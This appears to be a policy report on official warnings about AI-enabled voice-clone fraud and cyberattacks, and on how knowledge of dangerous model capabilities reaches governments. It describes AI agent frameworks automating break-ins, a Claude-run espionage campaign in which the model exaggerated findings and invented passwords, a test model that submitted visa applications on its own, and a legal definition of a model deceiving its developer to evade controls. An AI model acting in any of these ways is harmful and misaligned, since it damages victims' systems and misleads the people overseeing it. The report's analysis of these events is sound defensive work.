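The secret word and the return call are much better ideas, because they work however good the voice clone is. In *Testimony of Paul Benda*, given to a Senate committee on behalf of the American Bankers Association, Benda (2026) argued that older people should not be expected to tell a loved one from a synthetic voice in real time, and that the aim should be to ensure a convincing voice alone cannot trigger a payment.

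It is unclear whether frightened people ring back. There seems to be no published trial in which researchers taught families to use a secret word and then tested them weeks later with a cloned voice. Such a trial would be hard to run ethically, since it means persuading someone that a relative is in danger. Scammers also try to prevent the return call by demanding secrecy, saying that there is no time, or handing the phone to a supposed lawyer. If the telephone experiments are any guide, families would need reminding every few months, which a notice on a government website can't do.

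### Whom the notices leave out

In the deepfake alert, FinCEN noted that leading AI companies had promised controls against misuse, that criminals might get around them, and that anyone could modify open-source tools to remove them. But it addressed all its recommendations to banks and asked nothing of AI companies. The FBI addressed its recommendations to possible victims, telling them to keep recordings of their voices off the internet, and gave no advice to the companies that clone voices from such recordings.

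There are practical reasons for this. FinCEN supervises financial companies and has no authority over AI developers, whose duties to report to governments are newer and narrower than those of banks. An agency investigating a cloned-voice scam may also not know which tool made the voice. But a notice to voice-cloning companies could have recommended safeguards that some of them already used. When Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products in 2025, four had no technical barrier to cloning someone without consent, and some of those only asked the user to tick a box. The other two had safeguards such as making the speaker record a particular statement.

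The bankers' association wants new duties for other industries as well. Benda asked Congress for a law requiring online platforms to verify advertisers and investigate reports of fraudulent advertisements within 72 hours. He also wanted phone companies to check that callers have a right to the number they display. He cited a survey of 14 large banks in which social media companies took nearly two weeks on average to remove content impersonating a bank and ignored more than a fifth of removal requests. None of his eight recommendations applies to the makers of AI models.

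Banks have an interest in this argument, since duties placed on phone companies weaken the case for making banks pay. Since October 2024, Britain has instead required banks to refund most customers who are tricked into sending money to a criminal, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. A bank can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning about that payment. This gives banks a financial reason to write warnings that people will heed, though it could also tempt them to warn about everything.

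Rules for commercial voice-cloning services would make casual misuse harder, but they wouldn't affect tools that criminals have already downloaded. Criminals using those tools still need a way to contact victims and an account to receive the money, so duties on phone companies, platforms and banks apply whichever tool made the voice.

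## What have agencies and AI developers warned about AI-enabled cyberattacks?

Tools that anyone can download were also behind many of the break-ins that alarmed security agencies in the autumn of 2026. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November, covers these tools. The frameworks use AI agents to automate stages of a cyberattack, so a person can set a goal and leave much of the work to software. By then, CISA had responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. Agencies had predicted a rise in AI-assisted attacks for nearly three years, but they had expected skilled people to stay more closely involved.

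### Two British forecasts

The first forecast was *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published by Britain's NCSC in January 2024. The agency thought AI would almost certainly make attacks more frequent and more damaging over the next two years. It expected the biggest gains in phishing and other ways of deceiving people, especially for novices. It expected AI to give novices no help, and skilled groups very little, in moving from one machine to the next once inside a network. It thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. The agency assumed no major breakthrough in AI and warned that one could make the forecast wrong.

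The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, described finding and exploiting software flaws as the most important use of AI for attackers. It judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" because they would still need skilled people. British intelligence analysts use "unlikely" for a probability of roughly 25–35%, so the judgement left a fair chance that such attacks would appear by then. The report also considered technical surprise likely.

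The NCSC was right about attackers' methods. In both forecasts it expected attackers to get better at what they already did, and in November 2026 it found nothing new in the weaknesses they were exploiting. It also correctly predicted that criminals would use AI tools made for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems to find weaknesses.

The frameworks turned out to be free, although the analysts had expected skilled criminals to turn such tools into a paid service for beginners. In *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026), Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint said that people on Russian-language forums were asking for tutors to teach them to run the software. Gray was still watching for the pay-per-use services.

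Automation arrived sooner than the NCSC thought likely. Italy's cybersecurity agency reported attacks in which six AI agents, one of them coordinating the other five, compromised large numbers of systems within hours and without human help. The agents also moved through networks, a stage where the 2024 forecast expected AI to give novices no benefit. According to the Italian agency, inexperienced attackers can now achieve what used to take skill and money.

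Whether the 2025 forecast was wrong depends on what counts as an "advanced" attack. Most of the known cases involved familiar weaknesses, and people still set the objectives. But one reported case would count as advanced by most definitions. Amazon reported that Chinese hackers using a framework called Cairn had apparently discovered an unknown software flaw while breaking into several Asian universities (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

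In laboratory tests, too, AI models no longer needed a person at every stage of an attack. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models attack simulated networks. A version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three. Mythos also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. A real company with staff watching its network might be harder to attack.

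### Warnings about what models can do

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos had an unprecedented ability to find software flaws. The British government then wrote an open letter to business leaders about the threat from AI. According to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, the letter came with AISI's finding that Mythos was substantially better at attacking computer systems than any model it had tested before. AISI also found that such abilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. New Zealand's NCSC also named Mythos Preview in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* and described what it could do.

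Naming the model made these warnings more credible because sceptical readers could look up the test results. But it gave businesses no additional steps to take. Anthropic had given Mythos only to selected defenders, so a company couldn't tell whether an attacker had an equally capable model, and it couldn't block a model the way it blocks a network address. The British government recommended the same precautions as for other cyberattacks.

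On 22 June, in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), six officials from the Five Eyes countries, two of them American, warned company boards and executives about how soon frontier models would transform attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The officials cited no incident or test result and named no attacker, tool or model. The AFP report in CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years* connected the warning with Mythos.

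The officials asked organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install updates faster, deal with unsupported equipment, restrict access to important systems and rehearse for a break-in. They conceded that none of this was new. A statement to boards may still help security managers get money to replace old servers, because they can now show directors a warning signed by six senior officials. Nobody seems to have measured how many boards have funded such requests as a result.

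According to The Record, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software updates as people use AI to uncover old flaws. Owners of PHP websites had to install urgent updates in October. A company can prepare by checking how many such updates its staff could install in one week.

The Five Eyes officials were right that time was short, because agencies reported a wave of AI-assisted attacks within five months. But the attacks did not depend on access to a new frontier model like Mythos. The NCSC attributed their low cost to free frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell unauthorised access to commercial models. An executive who read the June statement as a warning about the next frontier release might have been waiting for the wrong event, though the five precautions would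 have helped either way.

### The accusation of copying

On 8 September, NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a different kind of warning, accusing six Chinese AI companies of distillation, or training their own models on the answers of American ones. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. MeriTalk reports that they had targeted versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, over millions of interactions since at least late 2024.

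The agencies said distillation was central to the companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reports. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to Defense One (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had made a similar accusation in an April memo. He also promised to share intelligence about the copying with American AI companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). China's embassy called the April claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

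In the September advisory, the agencies did name AI models, but as targets of copying, and said which ones each company had gone after. They also described how the companies disguised their requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. American developers can check their records for these methods, but the information is of little use to a hospital or a bank, which has no frontier model to copy.

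The developers had presumably seen much of the activity already, since the questions went to their own servers. Each could see only its own part, but the agencies could combine several, much as FinCEN does with banks' reports on different stages of a scam. A government can also publicly accuse a foreign company with less worry about commercial retaliation, but an advisory can't make the company stop.

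The copying matters for misuse because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, and if its maker releases it as an open-weight model, nobody can recall it. It is much less clear that copying contributed to the autumn's attacks. The Italian agency found attackers using a tool from DeepSeek, one of the accused companies, but that doesn't show where the underlying model got its abilities. Kratsios thought foreign developers should have little confidence in models built this way.

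A month later, the NSA joined the FBI in issuing a more conventional advisory about hackers linked to the Chinese government, who combined automated tools with manual work to steal sensitive data. It was meant to help organisations at risk of theft defend their networks against those particular hackers.

### The attack frameworks

Private companies were among the first to warn about the frameworks. Microsoft reported on 6 November that criminals were using Artex, the best known framework, against financial companies. The FBI sent a flash notice about Artex a week later, warning that people "with minimal technical expertise" could now attack many targets at once. Both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex.

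The British warning followed on 24 November. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, by three specialists at the NCSC, reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. It was written for organisations of all kinds and based on what organisations in several sectors had told the agency. The account in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, includes no count of incidents. The warning named Artex and five other frameworks but cautioned that "different tools come and go". The frameworks were faster, cheaper and more thorough than human attackers who lacked such tools.

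The specialists also reported that the frameworks generate a lot of conspicuous network activity, so defenders who monitor their networks can detect them easily, though that could change if someone builds a stealthier one. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. The specialists listed questions for readers to ask about their own systems. The list is useful because an AI agent can find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might have gone unnoticed for years.

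Other European agencies published warnings in the same week. Switzerland confirmed its first attacks in which an AI agent had helped with the break-in, including some on critical infrastructure. Claudia Plattner, who leads Germany's cybersecurity agency, said there might be an "avalanche" of attacks if autonomous hacking became cheap. Greig reports that, according to Canadian officials, attackers had in some cases gained privileged access to a victim's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing the target.

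CISA's alert named five frameworks: Artex, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. CISA wrote it for network defenders and based it on incidents the agency had dealt with. A spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies had suffered one. Otto links the frameworks to recent breaches at the CIA, the Treasury and the College Board, which runs American university entrance tests.

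CISA's central claim was that the frameworks change only the speed and scale of attacks, not attackers' methods or the flaws they target. This is reassuring for organisations that already update promptly and limit access, since they don't have to learn a new kind of defence. Amazon's report about the universities may be an exception, because organisations can't install an update for a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Faster attacks can also defeat a sound defence. A company may have every recommended control but, if its security staff work from nine to five, have nobody to respond to a three-hour attack that starts at midnight.

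Most of CISA's advice, such as taking systems off the internet, installing updates and requiring stronger logins, could have appeared in an alert five years ago. Its detection advice was more closely tied to the frameworks. CISA told defenders to watch for sudden bursts of activity, security software that has stopped working and unusual outgoing traffic. It also told organisations to decide in advance who may shut down a system during an attack.

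The alert contained no indicators, such as the attackers' network addresses, but these might not have helped much. Thousands of people can run the same free framework from different servers, so an address from one attack may not help identify the next. The software's behaviour is a better clue, and CISA could have published rules for detecting it that security programs can load directly. Instead it referred readers to notices from the FBI, Britain, Canada, Google and Microsoft. It also called the software "super intelligence (SI) agents", an odd term in an alert whose main point was that the methods were familiar.

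The FBI launched a public campaign called Countershift on the date of CISA's alert. The campaign sets out six steps for organisations, particularly those that run critical infrastructure. Director Kash Patel said it aimed to help them prepare, respond faster and report break-ins more easily. On 5 December, Newsweek reported another FBI warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

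Security specialists mostly welcomed the American notices, but some thought they came late. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos said in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) that if the FBI sees the same attack at three companies, the fourth should hear about it in time to act. It would need to know what to look for, what to do first and whom to call. Thomas also pointed out that someone at a small water utility who gets the alert at two in the morning must work out which machines can go offline without cutting off the water.

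John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more positive about the warnings and compared the government to a weather station. He said some organisations dislike them because they may later have to explain how they responded.

Specialists also wanted the government to pay for round-the-clock monitoring that small operators could share. More warnings won't help an operator that has nobody to read them, and outside help was getting scarce. Companies that investigate break-ins told Reuters they had seen 30–100% more cases over the past month than a year earlier.

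### Which warnings gave defenders something to do?

A warning can be about a particular attacker, a tool that many attackers use, or a general level of capability. The Five Eyes statement is the clearest example of a warning about general capability, while the November notices were mainly about tools.

| Warning | Main readers | Subject | Names an AI model? | What readers could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
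| NCSC forecasts, 2024 and 2025 | All organisations | Capability | No | Plan ahead |
| New Zealand's notice on frontier AI, 2026 | All organisations | Capability | Yes, Mythos Preview | Learn what the model can do |
| Five Eyes statement, 22 June 2026 | Boards and executives | Capability | No | Pay for five familiar precautions |
| Copying advisory, 8 September 2026 | US AI developers | Six companies | Yes, as targets | Search their records for disguised requests |
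| NCSC report, 24 November 2026 | All organisations | Tools | Only open models in general | Check their own systems against a list of questions |
| CISA alert, 30 November 2026 | Network defenders | Tools | No | Watch for bursts of activity and disabled security software |

Countershift and the FBI's December warning belong with the notices on tools, because both concern attacks already under way by many groups. The copying advisory probably gave the most specific leads of all these warnings, but only a few companies could use them. CISA's alert was useful to far more organisations, provided they had staff to monitor their networks.

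None of the agencies appears to have told defenders which model powered a particular break-in, although the Italian agency came close when it named DeepSeek's tool. Victims can seldom tell, because they see commands arriving on their machines and the same framework may work with different models. Even if an agency identified the model, it would have no obvious advice for the victim. The information would instead be useful to the model's developer, if it controls access, and to whoever sells that access. Yet neither the June statement nor CISA's alert contains a specific request to AI developers about misuse of their models.

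### When AI developers issue the warning

AI companies publish warnings of their own, which work like private advisories. On 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 100 other organisations signed an open letter about a brief "defenders' window" in which to strengthen security before AI-enabled attacks became more widespread. Like the Five Eyes statement, the letter was about capability in general, but it also asked AI developers to provide responsible access to their models, along with money, training and support, and to make sure that AI systems acting on their own remain traceable (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense*). The signatories also asked governments to pay to protect essential services that lack staff. Some signatories sell security products, so they would gain from the extra spending they called for.

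Misuse reports are more specific. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft named five state-linked hacking groups whose accounts they had closed, and judged that the models had so far given the groups only limited help. Google's threat intelligence team published its own study of misuse in January 2025, and that November it described and named several malicious programs that queried a language model while they ran. Other security companies can search for a named program, but they get little use from an account that another company has closed.

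The report that attracted the most attention came from Anthropic in November 2025, six months after the NCSC had called fully automated advanced attacks unlikely. Anthropic had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and concluded, with high confidence, that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of these organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude had also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords, so the attackers had to check its output.

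Many security specialists complained that the report contained no indicators. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, suspected that Anthropic didn't want others to be able to challenge its account. He also thought that existing security software would probably catch the attackers' tools, most of which were ordinary open-source programs. If so, indicators would have done little to stop the next attack, but they would still have let organisations search their old records for signs of an attack and let other researchers compare the activity with that of known Chinese groups.

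Anthropic's report addresses part of the complaint. The company had banned the attackers' accounts, notified organisations they had hit and worked with the authorities, so at least some of those in danger got a private warning. After publication, it corrected a passage that had exaggerated how fast the attackers sent requests. It does not seem to have released indicators of compromise, and outsiders still have to take the attribution largely on trust. Agencies often withhold evidence too, but Anthropic sells the product that its warning makes look powerful.

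Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyberattacks. It concluded that technical skill no longer separated the most dangerous users from the rest, and that the ability to organise AI systems to carry out an attack mattered more. Anthropic then adjusted its automated detection to look for this behaviour. A security agency that reached the same conclusion could only have published it and hoped that developers would act. The analysis covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, however, and users who hid their purpose well may have behaved differently.

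Developers also can't see much of the misuse that agencies reported in the autumn of 2026. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer receives no requests and has no account to close. Some of the most useful private-sector warnings therefore came from companies that can observe attacks on customers and networks whichever model the attackers use. Microsoft found Chinese state-backed groups using Artex, and Google saw attackers use Cairn against American aerospace companies.

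## How does knowledge of a dangerous capability reach a government?

A developer's employees are usually the first to learn what its frontier model can do. Before release, hardly anyone else has used the model, so there are no victims to file complaints and no attacks for a security company to notice. A government that wants to learn of a dangerous capability before someone misuses it has to test the model or hear about it from the developer. Either way, it normally needs the developer's cooperation.

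The United States once made part of that cooperation compulsory. In October 2023 President Biden used a Cold War law on industrial production to order companies training the largest models to report their safety-test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The current federal route is voluntary, and much of it is secret.

### The order of 2 June 2026

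The current arrangement comes from an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models", after consulting the director of CISA and several White House officials.

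A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, the developer can give officials access to the model for up to 30 days and help them choose "trusted partners", organisations that receive the model early to strengthen their defences.

The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to those other partners, which may happen well before the public release. A developer could give the NSA access on 1 March, a few banks and power companies access on 31 March and ordinary customers access in June. Because 30 days is a maximum, two days would also fit the wording. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

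Even the full 30 days is a short time to repair software. PHP's developers needed ten weeks to fix the PHP2Shell flaws. Officials could learn a good deal about a model in a month, but most of the flaws it had found would probably still be unfixed by then.

The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. Open models, which the NCSC found behind many of the autumn's attacks, seem to be outside the arrangement too. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes it as a review of certain models whose code is not public.

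The order also states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing. Developers may still feel they have little choice, because ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

### Following one finding

Suppose a developer discovers that an unfinished model can break into a well-defended network with almost no help. During the tests, the model also found 200 previously unknown flaws in widely used software and gave sound advice on making a dangerous pathogen. The developer decides to tell the government everything.

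| Stage | What the order provides | What the public doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The developer makes contact | It can ask whether the model is covered | Which developers take part, and on what terms |
| The government tests the model | Classified cyber tests and a decision by the NSA's director | The tests, the threshold and the results |
| Officials use the model | Access for up to 30 days | What happens if they object to its release |
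| Other organisations get early access | The developer and the government choose them together | Who they are and how others could qualify |
| The 200 flaws need repair | A clearinghouse checks and ranks them | Who runs it from day to day and how it protects the data |
| Someone might warn other defenders | Nothing specific | Whether any agency is responsible for deciding |

The pathogen result does not get past the second stage because the order has no test for it. The developer can still phone someone, but it would have to work out whom to call.

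The hacking result gets further, but only to the NSA, the developer and perhaps a few partners. Under the order, agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it doesn't mention sharing them with hospitals or water companies. It separately requires CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. This could help a small utility more than an advisory would, if the utility has someone who can use the model.

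If CISA wanted to warn the public about a model and the NSA wanted to keep quiet, it is also unclear who would settle the disagreement. Agencies that disagree over whether to disclose a software flaw can appeal to the National Security Council. But the June order gives the council no role, as Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* points out.

### Gold Eagle and the 200 flaws

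Software flaws have a much better path to the government. The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber director, and the White House announced it on 14 July as Gold Eagle (Mayer Brown, 2026). It is meant to coordinate reports of flaws and help distribute fixes. It also coordinates the search for flaws, so that teams don't scan the same code. That would have been useful in August, when Calif and OpenAI reported the same PHP flaw on the same day.

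CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that the White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving information on flaws and setting priorities for patches. But Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) adds that the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes. Anthropic was expected to take part.

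Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but saw some value in helping organisations decide what to patch first. The evidence on the known-exploited list supports both views. A clearinghouse that reports thousands more flaws without adding engineers to fix them will mostly increase the backlog.

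A bank might also hesitate to contribute. Pape's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that handing over flaws could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that the main protections come from the 2015 sharing act and may be temporary. The programme also may not stay voluntary. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026), bank supervisors could eventually mention it in their guidance, and a bank that had ignored it would then have to explain why.

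Even if Gold Eagle works perfectly, it will handle only the flaws. K&L Gates explains that it leaves the process for testing models unchanged, and nothing in the order requires a developer to tell the clearinghouse which model found a flaw or how easily. An engineer at a software company could receive one of the 200 reports, repair the flaw and never learn that a new model had found 199 others in the same week. Without that information, the engineer's managers would not know to prepare for more.

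### A framework that nobody outside can read

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework for testing models, and the White House said it had finished on 1 August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House has not published the text.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit for which Allen writes, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The government handed over 132 pages within about two weeks. The AI critic Gary Marcus saw them and thought they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides also reached an agreement over the documents in September, but on 30 October the administration declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release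 Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government's index of what it withheld is the best public guide to which records on the AI framework exist. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the index lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, including a seven-page document dated 31 July called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Protect Democracy had also asked which organisations were trusted partners, what terms companies had accepted for Gold Eagle and what legal authority the government relied on, but it received none of this information.

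Officials withheld the seven pages under exemptions for classified material, information that another law keeps secret, and internal deliberations. There is a reasonable case for the classification exemption. If the NSA published its tests, a developer could train a model to do badly on them, and foreign intelligence services would learn which abilities American officials fear. The exemption for internal deliberations is harder to understand, because the framework can't be entirely internal if companies have to follow it and, presumably, some have read it.

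Allen goes further and argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release their products. The order's text doesn't support that, since it expressly creates no licensing requirement. But the government won't release the document that would settle the question, so Allen's suspicion is predictable.

Some of the secrecy could end without revealing any test questions. A proposal listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* calls for independent assessment of models and published criteria for trusted partners. Publishing the criteria is the easier of the two. A regional electricity company could then check whether it qualifies, and either apply for early access or look for help elsewhere.

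### The task force

A newer group of officials has been trying to get developers to report problems sooner. On 29 September Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed. The accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, which probably accounts for the odd wording of CISA's November alert.

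The task force that oversees it, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. It has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The task force's research therefore includes biology, which the June order's tests still don't cover.

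Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the group. He also runs a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Defense Department, is to build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but they did not discuss any new rules, so it is unclear how they would respond to a delay.

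The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. This was an accident rather than misuse, and people could see that it had happened. Most items on Michael's list are also observable events. A company knows when hackers have stolen its files, but its staff may have to argue for weeks about whether a test score is worrying enough to report. Unless officials define "other issues", a developer could comply with the whole list without reporting what its next model can do.

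The 2015 sharing act doesn't allow an official channel at the Defense Department. If Michael puts the system there, in his own department, developers that use it may not get the act's protection from lawsuits, even for the kinds of information the act covers.

Geller noted that CISA is absent from the task force. This is odd because the agency has a role in the June order and in Gold Eagle. It may be helping privately, but the officials who publicly lead the effort come from intelligence, defence, personnel management and consumer protection, and none of their agencies writes the alerts that network defenders are used to reading. The planned AI-ISAC could give CISA its own channel.

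At its meeting on 12 November, the task force discussed standards for AI developers and victims' reports of attacks, according to EconoTimes. The accord's commitments got dates on 3 December. The six companies agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams, hire outside auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same day (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The auditors could be a valuable source, since they would see test results that no official has asked for. But they have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the five dated commitments obliges the companies to tell the government what the auditors find.

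### Governments that test for themselves

A government relies less on a developer's judgement if its own staff can test the model. Britain's AISI began testing models in late 2023 and had tested more than 30 by the end of 2025, many of them before release. The US Commerce Department set up a similar institute, which in August 2024 signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release. That winter the two institutes published joint reports on a version of Claude and on OpenAI's o1. Neither institute can make a company give it access to a model.

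The handling of a result depends a good deal on its type. In 2025 the American centre found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick on the AI itself could take over the session about half the time. The centre told OpenAI, which repaired the flaws within one business day. AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports on ways around its safeguards against biological misuse. This process was very close to coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and it worked because OpenAI could change its own product.

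AISI's result on Mythos in April 2026 was different. The model had no fault for Anthropic to repair, and the British government passed the finding on to business leaders. This is probably the clearest case so far of a capability test's result reaching the public through a government warning. It required no new law, but it did depend on Anthropic's willingness to give AISI access and AISI's freedom to publish. It also helped that Anthropic had already announced the capability, so the government had no secret to protect.

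The American centre's freedom to publish is in some doubt. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes how officials at the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This could get an alarming result to the president's staff within hours, but it could also make it harder to publish a result that embarrasses a company the White House favours or is quarrelling with. The June order doesn't help the centre much either, because it gives the Commerce Department a consulting role and leaves the decision on covered models to the NSA, which seldom publishes its reasons.

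### What developers tell one another

A developer's competitors may hear of a dangerous capability before any government official does. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that all its member companies (then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed an agreement to share information. It covers flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal or misuse a model, and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

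The Forum's agreement plainly includes the last category, test scores, but the 2015 sharing act probably doesn't protect them and they aren't on Michael's list. A developer that finds its model can help with pathogens could tell five rivals, who could then check whether their own models do the same. The rivals are best placed to act on this because each can add safeguards before release.

The agreement doesn't oblige Forum members to tell a government about a dangerous capability, although each remains free to. It binds only members, and the makers of many leading open-weight models are not members. A company that shares an alarming result also shows its rivals how far ahead it is, or gives them a reason to ask awkward questions about its release date. The Forum publishes too little to show how often members have shared information about a capability.

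Governments joined companies in making a similar promise in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call is also less useful for sharing knowledge of capabilities than the Forum's older and more private agreement, because an incident alert comes after something has gone wrong.

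### What the law requires

Developers have some legal duties to report, though in the United States these come from state laws. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of the most capable models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice sets out in detail how a company can meet them.

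| Law | What a developer must report | To whom | How fast | Does a capability count before any harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Critical safety incidents; for large developers, also summaries of catastrophic risks from using models internally | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days for incidents; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger; summaries normally every three months | Not as an incident, with one exception; it can appear in a summary |
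| RAISE Act (New York) | Safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Mostly no |
| AI Act (EU) | That a model meets the test for "systemic risk"; serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Two weeks for the model; "without undue delay" for incidents | The model counts, usually because of the computing power used to train it |
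| Code of practice (EU) | A safety report on each such model; serious incidents | The AI Office | Normally by release for the report; 2 to 15 days for a first incident report, depending on the harm | Yes, in the safety report |

California defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. The exception in the table, which requires no death or injury, is a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that explains to a user how to make a pathogen has not deceived its developer, so the developer need not file an incident report.

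The quarterly summaries are more promising. They cover the period when a company is using a powerful model internally but hasn't released it, which is when outsiders know least. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million has to send them and must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. But the developer writes both documents and decides how alarming they sound. The Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with fires and earthquakes, may pass incident reports to the federal government but isn't required to.

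New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, which counted certain events as incidents if they gave evidence of an increased risk of serious harm, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would follow, and these dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's. New York kept its shorter deadline of three days, compared with California's fifteen. The shorter deadline is valuable when attackers are already using a stolen model, but it is no use for a capability that doesn't count as an incident.

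The EU comes closest to requiring companies to report what a security agency would want to know. A company that signs the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives the AI Office a report on what its model can do, how it tested for systemic risks such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must show that it complies with the AI Act in some other way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply.

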